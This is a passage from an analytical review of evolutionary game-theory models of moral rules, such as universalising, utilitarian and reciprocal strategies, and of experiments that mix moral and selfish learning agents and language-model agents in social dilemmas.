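With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1, a punishment of 1.5 and a cost of punishing of 0.5, the reciprocators' advantage is −4z² + 3.5z − 0.5, where z is their share of the population. The advantage is zero at shares of 18 and 70 per cent. If reciprocators start above 18 per cent, their share settles at 70 per cent, and if they start below it, they die out.

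Without punishment, the stable share of reciprocators is (b − 2c)/(b − c), or 50 per cent. Punishment raises that share, and it raises average earnings from 0.75 to 1.13 despite the losses it causes. But reciprocators who punish can spread only from a share above 18 per cent, because when they are rare they have to punish nearly everyone they meet. Reciprocators who don't punish can spread from any share above zero.

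The remaining 30 per cent of defectors help keep the mix stable. If they disappeared, reciprocators would have nobody to punish, and agents who always help would do as well as reciprocators. These unconditional helpers could then become common by chance and let defectors return. While defectors are present, unconditional helpers do worse than defectors because both have bad reputations but only the helpers give up some of their payoff to help.

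This protection also lets the mix survive when the reciprocators' strategy carries an extra cost, as long as that cost is below about 0.27 per round with the numbers above. But reciprocators must remember whether someone helped them and know every partner's reputation, and the main model assumes that observers never make mistakes. Sasaki and Uchida leave disagreement about reputations to later work.

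### A second game

Cooperators can also recover their losses in a different game. Salahshour's *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* models pairs who play a prisoner's dilemma and then a second game, in which each player can respond to what the other did in the first. Prisoner's dilemmas therefore make up half of all games, far above the limit for the universalising rule.

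Suppose that the second game is a snowdrift game where one player can yield to the other. If both yield, they get 3 each, and if neither does, they get 0. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. A norm can evolve under which defectors yield to cooperators and cooperators don't yield to defectors. For a cooperator and a defector to be in equilibrium under this norm, the cost of cooperating with a defector must be smaller than the advantage of not being the one who yields:

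P − S < T′ − S′.

Here P is the payoff to each of two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, and S is the payoff to a lone cooperator. In the second game, the player who doesn't yield gets T′ and the one who does gets S′. With the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, the cost is 1 − 0 = 1 and the advantage is 5 − 1 = 4, so the condition holds easily.

The four average payoffs show how cooperators survive. Two cooperators make the same move in the first game, as do two defectors, so that move can't distinguish the players in the second game. These pairs play the mixed equilibrium there and get 5/3 each.

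| | Meets a cooperator | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 3 + 5/3 = 4.67 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Defector earns | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 5/3 = 2.67 |

When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator still earns less (5, while the defector earns 6). But it earns far more than another defector would in its place, so it meets the entry condition. The formula for x* gives a stable mix with 7/11 cooperators (64 per cent), in which everyone earns about 4.8, compared with 2.67 in a population of defectors.

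The norm develops in stages. When all possible strategies start out equally common, cooperation nearly disappears at first. Yielding to cooperators then barely lowers an agent's payoff because cooperators are rare, so this habit can spread. Once enough agents yield to cooperators, cooperation becomes advantageous and soon common. Defectors usually remain, although they die out in a version that pairs a helping game with this snowdrift game if the cost of helping is below 2/3.

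If the second game is a stag hunt, cooperation can also last, but it arises from far fewer starting points. Defectors can already hunt stag with each other, so they gain nothing by treating cooperators better.

Agents in this model need to see what their partner did in the prisoner's dilemma or, if they play the second game with someone else, hear what that person did. Cooperation survives some false reports but collapses if there are too many. Agents don't need moral motives, because the norm helps each of them avoid a damaging clash in the second game. Salahshour also found that whether the norm evolves depends on the cost of cooperating, not on how much it benefits the partner. The same process could therefore sustain a costly custom that benefits nobody.

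## Does a rule's share of the population show that it is right?

A moral rule can hold a large share of the population without being right. Selection can preserve spite, as in the fishing example, or a burdensome custom that benefits nobody. Selfish agents still make up 40 per cent of the population against the most successful moral rule, and few people would take that as evidence that selfishness is right. Studtmann and colleagues compare two standards for judging moral rules. They leave the choice between the standards to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, but still draw some strong conclusions about Kant and utilitarianism.

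### Two standards, two winners

The first standard comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who called a rule optimific if things would go best when everyone follows it. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, argues that Kant's Formula of Universal Law, once revised in two ways, supports rule consequentialism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences. According to Philosophy Now's *On What Matters by Derek Parfit*, this is because optimific principles are the only ones everyone could rationally will to be universal laws.

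The second standard is viability. A rule is viable if it can persist among selfish agents under random matching. The universalising-or-utilitarian rule is viable and is the optimific winner, but the universalising-or-selfish rule keeps a larger share of the population, so Studtmann and colleagues call it the "realist's champion".

They think an optimific rule suits agents who know that everyone will follow it, such as angels in heaven or two idealised people working out a social contract. For anyone who thinks moral rules should account for real-world imperfections, they suggest the rule that does best when some agents are selfish.

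Philosophers call this problem the ideal world objection. Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* describes it as the problem of rules that would be great for everyone to follow but are extremely poor guides when some people don't. Perl gives the example of pacifism in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*. If everyone accepted a rule against violence, nobody would need to defend themselves, but in the actual world the rule would leave its followers defenceless. Perl replies that one of the two kinds of ideal world objection begs the question. Brad Hooker instead changes the test to ask which rules would be best if about 90 per cent of people accepted them.

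Hooker's version favours the universalising-or-utilitarian rule over the universalising-or-selfish rule that the realist prefers. If 90 per cent of agents follow the rule and the rest are selfish, the simulated payoffs give an average of 42.7 for the universalising-or-utilitarian rule and 39.3 for the universalising-or-selfish rule. No rule beats the universalising-or-utilitarian one at any fixed share above 16 per cent.

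So the two standards give different results because viability lets the share change, not because it includes selfish agents. Once selection has lowered the share following the universalising-or-utilitarian rule from 90 to 37 per cent, the population earns less than it would with the universalising-or-selfish rule. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether teaching or law can keep adherence high.

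### Is the universalising principle essential?

Studtmann and colleagues call deontology essential to morality because every viable rule in their simulation includes the universalising principle. That principle is also viable alone, and combining it with other principles improves what a rule's followers earn from each other. Utilitarianism isn't viable alone, and adding it to the universalising-or-selfish rule lowers that rule's share of the population. Studtmann and colleagues conclude that utilitarianism is not equal to deontology.

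They even rank maximin alongside utilitarianism, partly because adding maximin to the universalising-or-selfish rule doesn't reduce that rule's share. They anticipate the objection that maximin contributes nothing there and answer that it at least doesn't interfere, but this credits maximin for having no effect.

The larger problem is that the results depend on the games. Suppose that agents play the two games below equally often, and that selfish pairs are equally likely to play each equilibrium. The last three columns show average payoffs.

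| Game | A | B | C | D | Universalising agent with a selfish partner | Utilitarian agent with a selfish partner | Selfish agent with a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | −4 | 5 | 1 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of both | | | | | 0 | 2.5 | 1.67 |

In this stag hunt, hare hunters compete for the same hares, so a lone hare hunter gets 3 but two get only 1 each. A utilitarian agent therefore hunts stag whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner hunts stag too. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector would lower the utilitarian agent's payoff by 5 and raise its partner's by only 4, so the utilitarian agent defects.

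Utilitarian agents can enter this selfish population and take over, because they earn about 2.8 from each other while a selfish agent earns 2.5 from them. All 16 rules that include the universalising principle fail. Under that principle, cooperation is worth 3 even with a defector, and mutual defection is worth only 1 under any of the five principles, so agents who can universalise always cooperate with defectors and lose 4.

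A different choice of games can reverse the verdict on utilitarianism. These two games favour utilitarian agents by design, but they show that the universalising principle is essential only for some ranges of games. Even in the random games, the principle's success depends on which outcome pairs of selfish agents settle on.

Many utilitarians would also object to how the simulation represents them. The simulated agents calculate in every encounter, but a utilitarian can use welfare to judge which rule people should follow without asking them to do that. The optimific standard used here ranks rules by average payoff, which is itself a utilitarian method.

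### How Kantian is the modelled universaliser?

Kant's test applies to maxims, the principles on which people act, whereas the agent in the model tests single actions. The philosophers Braham and van Hees made this point about Roemer's similar theory, and Roemer replied that they were presumably right.

The difference matters in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone could adopt the maxim "Cooperate with those who cooperate", and if they did, they would all cooperate. But the maxim permits defecting against a defector, so someone who universalised it would avoid the losses that the modelled universaliser suffers with selfish partners.

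Kant also didn't choose between maxims by their payoffs. He asked whether a person could consistently will that everyone act on a given maxim. Borrowing money on a false promise fails this test because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, describes one phase of this procedure as asking what the world would be like if everyone did what one is considering.

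The modelled agent keeps that phase, but then picks the action that would give the highest payoff if everyone took it. This is close to rule consequentialism applied to single actions. Studtmann and colleagues exclude asymmetric games partly to keep concern for consequences out of the rule, but their universaliser already compares the consequences of everyone taking each action.

They also argue that if a rule's share of the population determines whether it is right, then one should not always act on a universalisable rule, because the universalising-or-selfish rule does better. They think Kant would object that this criterion is consequentialist. They reply that agents who follow the universalising-or-selfish rule must choose between selfishness and the moral law, a choice that Kant considered central to autonomy.

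But Kant did not think both choices were acceptable. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann say that an agent has moral agency only if it can choose between at least two principles. In their framework, an agent that always ranked empathy above selfishness would in effect have ruled out selfishness before the game began. A committed Kantian rules out selfishness in much the same way, by always putting the moral law first, so it is hard to distinguish firm moral commitment from a lack of moral choice within the framework.

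Universalising agents also need a way to decide what counts as doing the same thing in asymmetric games. Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, lets agents imagine others acting equivalently under some criterion. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, treats actions as alike if together they divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally. Suppose two people would earn 6 and 2 without cooperating and 12 in total if they cooperated. Dividing the extra 4 equally gives them 8 and 4, while dividing it in proportion to their original earnings gives them 9 and 3. Someone has to decide which division is fair before agents can apply the universalising rule.

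*Universalization and altruism* (Laslier, 2023) adds a first stage in which chance assigns the roles. A strategy then specifies an action for each role, and a pure universaliser values it by the average payoff across roles if both players adopt it, which is the same average a utilitarian uses. Laslier proves that if universalisers do not randomise, any equilibrium among them in this extended game is also an equilibrium among altruists in the original game. The reverse does not hold, because two altruists can still both hunt hare in equilibrium. The modelled versions of Kant and utilitarianism are therefore less opposed in this setting than the contest between them suggests.

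### Must a moral rule be able to survive?

Studtmann and colleagues accept that someone could reject viability as a requirement, for instance because morality also applies where evolution has no influence. They reply that a rule's ability to persist among selfish agents still deserves philosophical attention. Viability also provides a simple test for those who think a moral rule must work among imperfect agents.

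An example in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* supports the claim that a moral code needs some followers to be right. If nobody would accept a seemingly ideal code, it is hard to see how someone concerned with consequences could endorse it. But the example doesn't show that a rule with 60 per cent of the population is more correct than one with 37 per cent.

The viability test may also be too strict. Studtmann and colleagues stress that their eight rules can evolve without kin selection, reputation or punishment. That is a striking explanation of how morality could arise, but people have relatives, reputations and laws, so a rule that needs this support could still be a good one for them.

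### Can evolutionary games explain morality at all?

Other philosophers question whether such models explain morality, let alone justify it. Much of their criticism concerns Brian Skyrms's 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*. In one of Skyrms's models, two people each demand part of a cake. They get what they ask for if their demands total no more than the whole cake, and otherwise they get nothing. Under the replicator equation, most populations end up with everyone demanding half.

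Some populations get stuck with unequal demands. If two thirds of people demand four slices out of ten and the others demand six, everyone averages four. A newcomer who demands five gets five only when matched with someone who demands four, and so averages 3.3. A little assortment can prevent such traps.

In *Games Social Animals Play*, Kitcher (1999) objects that explaining equal division does not explain a concept of justice. In the model, a greedy newcomer earns less and disappears, but the model doesn't explain why anyone would resent the greed. Kitcher considers a second problem more serious. Among our ancestors, one party to a dispute was usually strong or fast enough to take what it wanted, and weaker animals depended on allies. Onlookers also saw what happened and later treated the participants differently, so the payoffs from a single encounter leave out much of what was at stake.

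D'Arms (2000) argues in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* that modellers must first say what morality is. If morality essentially involves sanctions, a model has to account for them, and Skyrms's model does not. Studtmann and colleagues' simulation partly answers these objections because its moral agents have standards of evaluation, not just fixed behaviour. But the agents feel no guilt and do not punish anyone.

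In *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality*, Levy questions the assumption that people adopt whatever behaviour has the highest payoff. People also learn morals from parents and prominent individuals, and conform to what is common. Levy doubts that Skyrms's results would hold if models included these kinds of learning. He sees progress in understanding the models, but little in explaining how actual norms arose.

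Conformity could also change the result for moral rules. Suppose the more common of two rules gets a bonus in proportion to its lead, up to 7 when nearly everyone follows it. The universalising-or-selfish rule gains only 6.5 from entering a selfish population, so it can no longer spread from a few agents. But if it starts above about 16 per cent of the population, it takes over completely. Its final share would then depend on its starting share as well as on payoffs.

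J. McKenzie Alexander, who has built many such models, raised a more general objection in 2007. Whatever a modeller calls a strategy, the model only shows why agents behave as if they were punishing wrongdoers, not why people really punish. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, illustrates this with a world of people who behave as we do but have no moral motives, and follow rules of punishment and sharing purely because doing so benefits them.

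Volkov's reply starts from emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Psychologists often define an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do, and a model can represent both. On this view, morality consists of having the motive, even when the agent doesn't act on it.

As a demonstration, Volkov simulates a prisoner's dilemma on a network of 200 agents, some of whom can feel anger. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. In one version, an angry cooperator loses 1 in distress when its partner defects. If it punishes, it loses 0.5 and gains 2 in satisfaction, while the defector loses 2 and ends up with less than it would have got by cooperating. Angry and calm cooperators can coexist in this version. With other settings, everyone has the capacity for anger but some still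 defect, and Volkov counts that population as completely moral.

Volkov calls the model "woefully bad" as an account of anger and concedes that no such model can explain what emotions feel like. He argues that the more realistic detail models include about emotions, the less plausible it is to read them as describing behaviour alone. He leaves it to later work to determine whether the models fit human prehistory.

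The model also seems to count feelings as gains when comparing the two types' success. An angry cooperator that punishes a defector ends up with 1.5, compared with 1 for a calm cooperator, but would have only 0.5 without the distress and satisfaction. If selection acted on material payoffs alone, anger would have to make up for the payoff lost by punishing by getting partners to cooperate more often.

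## What has happened when moral and selfish artificial agents were mixed?

In the simulation by Studtmann and colleagues, agents solve each game mathematically and play one of its equilibria. Other researchers have mixed moral and selfish agents that learn by trial and error or reason in words. Moral agents survived in several of these experiments, but usually because they could remember their partners, avoid the bad ones or talk to them first. No experiment has tested whether a moral rule that loses to selfishness one-on-one can keep a stable share under random matching, though one from November 2026 comes fairly close.

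### Learners with moral rewards

The method began with reinforcement learning, in which a program first acts at random and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring it reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared a selfish learner, whose reward was its own payoff, with learners that had moral rewards:

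- The utilitarian learner's reward was the total payoff of both players.
- The deontological learner lost 5 points whenever it defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round.
- The equality learner's reward was larger the closer the two payoffs were.
- The kindness learner gained 5 points each time it cooperated.

Another type combined equality with kindness and behaved almost exactly like the kindness learner. None of these learners follows the universalising rule. The "deontological" learner follows a norm of conditional cooperation, and its reward does not favour any particular response to a defector.

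Tennant and colleagues had each pair of learners play the same game for 10,000 rounds and ran every pairing 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. The selfish learner ended up defecting against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological and kindness learners always cooperated, so they earned 3 from each other and 1 from a selfish partner. A selfish learner would have earned 2 from that same partner. All three rules therefore fail the entry condition, and they would die out under the replicator equation.

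The equality learner protected itself better because it always ended up defecting against a selfish partner. Both then got 2, the same as two selfish learners. Two equality learners avoided mutual defection in half of the runs, so they averaged at least 2.25. By the earlier formula, equality learners would spread through a selfish population from any share above zero, much like Curry and Roemer's Kantians, who cooperate only with each other.

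In the volunteer's dilemma, a version of hawk-dove, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 2. The selfish learner exploited the cooperative moral learners in about 57 per cent of runs and cooperated with them in the rest, so the moral learners averaged about 2.9. Two selfish learners both cooperated in 21 per cent of runs and both defected in at most 25 per cent, so they averaged at least 3.0. The moral learners' average is again lower, but 100 runs are too few to be sure of such a small difference.

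In the stag hunt, these moral partners always hunted stag by the end, but the selfish learner joined them in only a little over 55 per cent of runs. When its partner was a fixed program that always cooperated, it learned to hunt stag every time. The difference probably comes from the early rounds, when both learners are still acting at random and hunting hare is safer, so a selfish learner can settle on hare before its partner becomes reliable. Most of the universalising rule's advantage comes from selfish partners who join it in hunting stag, and these selfish learners often failed to do so because they had to discover what their partner was like.

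This experiment shows what each type earns from each kind of partner, but it doesn't test coexistence, because the pairs were fixed and no type could become more common.

### Learners that choose their partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, then put 16 learners into one population. They kept the selfish type and the four moral types and added four antisocial types with the opposite rewards, such as a learner that tried to minimise the total payoff. In each of nine populations, one type had eight members and each of the others had one. In each of 30,000 episodes, every learner saw what all the others had done last, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Tennant and colleagues ran each population 20 times.

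Cooperation was highest, at around 70 per cent, in populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, but the selfish learners in them still mostly defected. Among utilitarians, selfish learners cooperated more at first, but their cooperation had fallen to 10 per cent by the second half of training. They cooperated for longer only in populations with a majority of equality learners, where they did so nearly 40 per cent of the time, about as often as the equality learners themselves. One possible reason is that a selfish partner loses nothing by defecting against an unconditional cooperator, whereas an equality learner tends to defect against defectors.

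Deontological learners earned the least of all. Their reward included a penalty for defecting against a cooperator, and the surest way to avoid it was to choose partners who defect. They therefore sought out the most aggressive types, which exploited them. In Wang and Wu's theory, by contrast, moral agents use partner choice to leave bad partners.

The number of learners of each type never changed, so this experiment doesn't test whether the types can coexist either. Tennant and colleagues report that moral learners generally earned less than selfish and antisocial ones. If selection had acted on those earnings, the moral types would generally have declined from these starting shares, even with partner choice.

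*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) relies on reputation instead. Members of a majority and a minority group play a helping game and can see each other's reputations. If the majority defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority doesn't prevent cooperation within the majority. When help was worth little to the recipient, learners reached cooperation only if some of them were cooperative at the start. The learners all cared only about their own payoffs, so the experiment is about which norms make cooperation profitable for selfish agents.

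### Language models as hunter-gatherers

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can act on a moral disposition that a researcher describes to them in words. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, used the model GPT-5-mini to simulate a small prehistoric society. Agents gather plants, hunt animals, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. They lose health over time and die if it runs out. Every run starts with eight agents, two of each type:

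- Universal agents help everyone and harm no one, even those who exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who treat others the same way.
- Kin-focused agents help only their relatives.
- Selfish agents help nobody. They have children but don't feed them.

Children inherit their parent's type, so a type's share can grow through reproduction. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

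| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality survive most stably and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. The totals support this, but they come from very few runs, and reciprocal agents did no better than selfish ones when food was plentiful. Each type also started with two agents, so one or two failed hunts could eliminate a type by chance.

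The selfish agents have a further handicap because they never feed their children, who start life with very little health and usually need food from a parent. Some of the selfish agents' failure may come from this neglect. They are also not selfish in the sense used so far, since an agent that aimed to maximise its reproductive success would feed its children if that left it with more descendants.

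Zhou and colleagues report that when food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked each other first, because they saw others of their type as direct competitors. This fits the entry condition, which requires selfish agents to do badly with each other. But selfish agents rarely killed each other, and other agents also refused to work with them and sometimes attacked them, so the survival counts can't show how much the infighting mattered.

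The other mechanism is misjudgment. Reciprocal agents that couldn't see others' types sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and lost a useful partner. Universal agents help everyone, so they didn't need to judge others, and others had no reason to mistake them for enemies. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types, while selfish agents survived in none.

The earlier result that hidden types favour selfishness, which this one appears to contradict, assumes one-off encounters between strangers. The hunter-gatherers lived together, remembered what others had done and chose whom to hunt with, so they soon recognised the selfish agents. Their society therefore shows how memory and partner choice can help moral agents, but it doesn't test random matching.

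The outcomes also depend on the details of the simulation. The first version of Zhou, Tang and colleagues' paper (2025) used an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, and reported a few illustrative runs. Selfish agents took over when communication took up time, because the moral agents negotiated for too long. In the later version, which limits agents to one round of talking before they act, selfish agents survived in only one run out of four, though the ethics section still mentions the old result. The success of kin-focused agents when food is plentiful seems more robust, since they also did best with two other language models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5.

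### Models that lose by acting morally

Zhou and colleagues told each agent which morality to follow. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, gave language models no such instruction and observed how the models behaved when acting morally lowered their payoffs. Their test, MoralSim, places a repeated prisoner's dilemma or public goods game inside a business story. In one story, two partners have agreed to report their earnings honestly. In another, rival companies can gain customers by training their AI on private data. In the third, rival manufacturers can make a household cleaner more cheaply if they harm the environment.

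In the main experiment, nine models faced partners that always cooperated or always defected. The share of moral actions ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Some models behaved very differently when the games had a moral story. GPT-4o, for example, cooperated 20 per cent of the time in the plain games and 68 per cent in the moral ones.

Models that acted more morally had lower payoff scores. On a scale where 0 is the worst payoff available in each round and 100 the best, GPT-4o-mini scored 24 and Qwen scored 92. Each model's moral share and payoff score add up to almost exactly 100 because Backmann and colleagues compare each choice with the alternatives while holding the partner's action fixed, and in these games cooperating then always yields less than defecting. The score therefore excludes any benefit from being treated better later and any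 harm that selfish agents do to each other.

Backmann and colleagues also paired four of the models with each other in the environmental story. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained fairly cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B rarely cooperated with anyone. These pairings resemble mixed encounters between moral and selfish agents, but no model could become more common by earning more. MoralSim measures how willing models are to act morally when doing so lowers their earnings, but it doesn't test whether the willing models would survive.

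### When users copy whatever earns more

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, let successful agents spread in a population of 512. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude and turn them into computer code. Agents then played 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64 and saw only how many members of their group had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't recognise anyone's type.

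The three games were a public goods game; a collective-risk game, in which at least half of the group must contribute to prevent a disaster; and a game of harvesting a shared resource that can run out. After each generation, every agent compared its earnings with those of another agent chosen at random and might copy that agent's model and attitude. Willis and colleagues did 100 runs of 2,000 generations for each game and group size. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best.

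| Game | Group size | Collective share | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

These shares may look stable only because of mutation, whereas a truly stable mix would last without it. In every generation, each agent's attitude has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random. If both attitudes earned the same, this alone would keep the Collective share at 50 per cent on average. A share of 11 per cent therefore suggests that Collective agents earn less than Selfish ones and remain in the population because mutation keeps bringing them back.

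The 56 per cent share in the shared-resource game is not strong evidence for moral agents either. Gemini strategies made up 84 per cent of that population, split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Gemini's Collective and Selfish strategies also behaved more alike in this game than those of the other two models, so there was little difference between them for selection to act on.

Willis and colleagues suggest that Collective agents do better in small groups because some of these groups happen to contain only Collective agents, who then earn a lot. A simpler explanation for the public goods game is that agents in larger groups also had a stronger incentive not to contribute. The game doubles each contribution and divides it among the group, so a contributor gets back half of their contribution in a group of 4 but only 3 per cent in a group of 64.

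Of these experiments, this one has matching and selection closest to the theory's. Its result fits the theory's prediction for agents whose types are hidden. It can't show whether moral agents would persist if others knew their type.

A strategy can become more or less common without selection. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes studied language-model agents in a helping game where the top half of earners survived each generation and advised the newcomers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that cooperation in their study rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a bias in how new agents revise strategies, which could cause such trends by itself. The 2026 market experiment adds a comparison population without selection to detect such a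 bias.

### A measured payoff table

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, measured how much each type of agent earns with each type of partner. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small language model. A neutral agent tries to maximise its own payoff, a benevolent one avoids deceiving or exploiting its partner, and a deceptive one misleads its partner for its own benefit. Each pair played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and one action in ten was randomly reversed. The researchers ran every pairing 15 times with messages between the players and 15 times without.

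The table gives each agent's average payoff per round. These figures are probably from the games with messages, because they favour benevolent agents, which took over only in those games.

| Agent | With a neutral partner | With a deceptive partner | With a benevolent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

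When a neutral agent meets a deceptive one, the deceptive agent earns more, 1.69 against 1.55. But two deceptive agents earn only 1.45 each, so a neutral agent earns more against a deceptive agent than another deceptive agent would. Neutral agents also earn much more from each other than a deceptive agent earns from them. By the earlier formula, neutral agents would therefore take over from any starting share of the population above zero.

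The theory predicts this effect for calculating agents, and here it appears with language models. However, the agents that benefit are neutral, not moral. They care only about their own payoffs, so the theory would call them selfish, and their rivals are worse than selfish.

The benevolent agents, the moral type here, out-earn neutral partners one-on-one, by 2.34 to 1.84. Despite their name, they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. Their gain from entering a neutral population is 2.34 − 2.33 = 0.01, which is too small to establish with 15 games. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times to check the uncertainty, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the samples with messages, and an all-neutral one was stable in 86 per cent without messages.

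These agents also play the same partner for 30 rounds and can withhold cooperation from one who has cheated them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also report a four-player game in which agents can't withhold cooperation from only the cheater. Each player either harvests apples or cleans up pollution that would otherwise destroy the harvest for everyone. When the agents could send messages, a deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while they earned 1.38 each. It often promised to clean and then harvested. Without messages, its lead was much smaller, at 3.76 to 2.14.

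Tirapongprasert and colleagues also placed a lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones. Because it earned 0.79 while the deceptive agents earned 3.32 each, the researchers conclude that benevolent agents can't invade. But the entry condition depends on whether 0.79 is more than deceptive agents earn in groups of their own. They could earn even less there if nobody cleans and the harvest collapses.

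### What a direct test would need

A direct test would measure four averages, w(M,M), w(M,S), w(S,M) and w(S,S), in encounters where partners meet once, exchange no messages and know each other's rule. Researchers could then vary how often agents know their partner's rule. They would also have to check that agents follow their assigned rule, as Zhou and colleagues did by having another model classify each agent's type from its behaviour, with 89 per cent accuracy.

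The choice of games matters as much as the choice of agents. Most of the experiments described here use prisoner's dilemmas or public goods games, where the universalising rule is weakest. A fair test would include many stag hunts and hawk-dove games and record how often selfish language models fail to coordinate in them, since the rule's advantage depends on those failures.

The number of encounters needed to detect a moral agent's advantage is a practical obstacle. In the random games that Studtmann and colleagues used, a universalising agent gains only 0.056 per encounter by entering a selfish population, while payoffs vary by about 0.5 from one game to the next. It would take roughly 600 encounters of each kind to make the gain twice its standard error. Using the same games for both types would reduce this number.

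Researchers could then put the four averages into the formula for the stable share and compare the prediction with an actual population. Some studies already use parts of this design. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the replicator equation to a measured payoff table for three types of agent built on the model Kimi-K2. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixes two language models in randomly drawn groups of six, lets agents copy better earners and varies the population size. To test moral rules, researchers would start some populations above the predicted share and others below it, let agents meet many partners before copying anyone, and leave out mutation. If the theory is right, both sets of populations should move towards the predicted share.

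## How far does the model fit AI agents in use?

AI agents that buy, negotiate or share work for different owners fit some of the model's assumptions better than people do. Owners can replace them quickly, and an agent's code or model name may reveal its rule before it acts. But the agents may not meet at random, and we don't know how often their encounters are prisoner's dilemmas. The universalising rule also depends on selfish agents settling on poor outcomes with each other. The evidence so far suggests that language models do this more in hawk-dove games than in games where they have to choose the same action.

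### Who selects the agents, and by what measure

An owner choosing between two models usually can't choose the other side's agent, so the useful comparison is what each model earns against the same opponent. If that opponent is selfish, this comparison is the entry condition.

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with ten open-weight models and five games. Owners in the study see only their own agent's results, and never learn which model the opponent used or what it gained. The main score weights payoff and low running cost equally, but Mammadli and colleagues also mention an alternative, the share of encounters in which an agent beats its opponent.

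A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Mammadli and colleagues used Chicken, a version of hawk-dove in which players dare or swerve. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. On a payoff scale from 0 to 100, those two averaged about 87 and the 8B version averaged 70, the lowest of the ten models. But a model that always swerves can at best tie with its opponent, so an owner who counted wins would keep the 8B version. A market full of such owners would eliminate moral agents that lose one-on-one.

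Running costs can also reverse a ranking. Qwen 3.5 35B earned the most in the stag hunt, but once running costs were counted, it scored 75, behind the much smaller Granite 4.1 3B at 87. A moral rule that takes long deliberation could lose its share because of running costs alone. Selection is also noisy, since the number of differences between models that Mammadli and colleagues could detect levelled off only at about 150 matches per pairing. An owner who had seen only a dozen deals would often keep the wrong agent.

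The replicator equation fits least well when developers retrain their models, because one release can change a large part of the population at once. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. According to Affonso, neither capability gains nor announced changes in training predict such shifts. These shifts could easily outweigh the slow effect of owners switching to agents that earn more.

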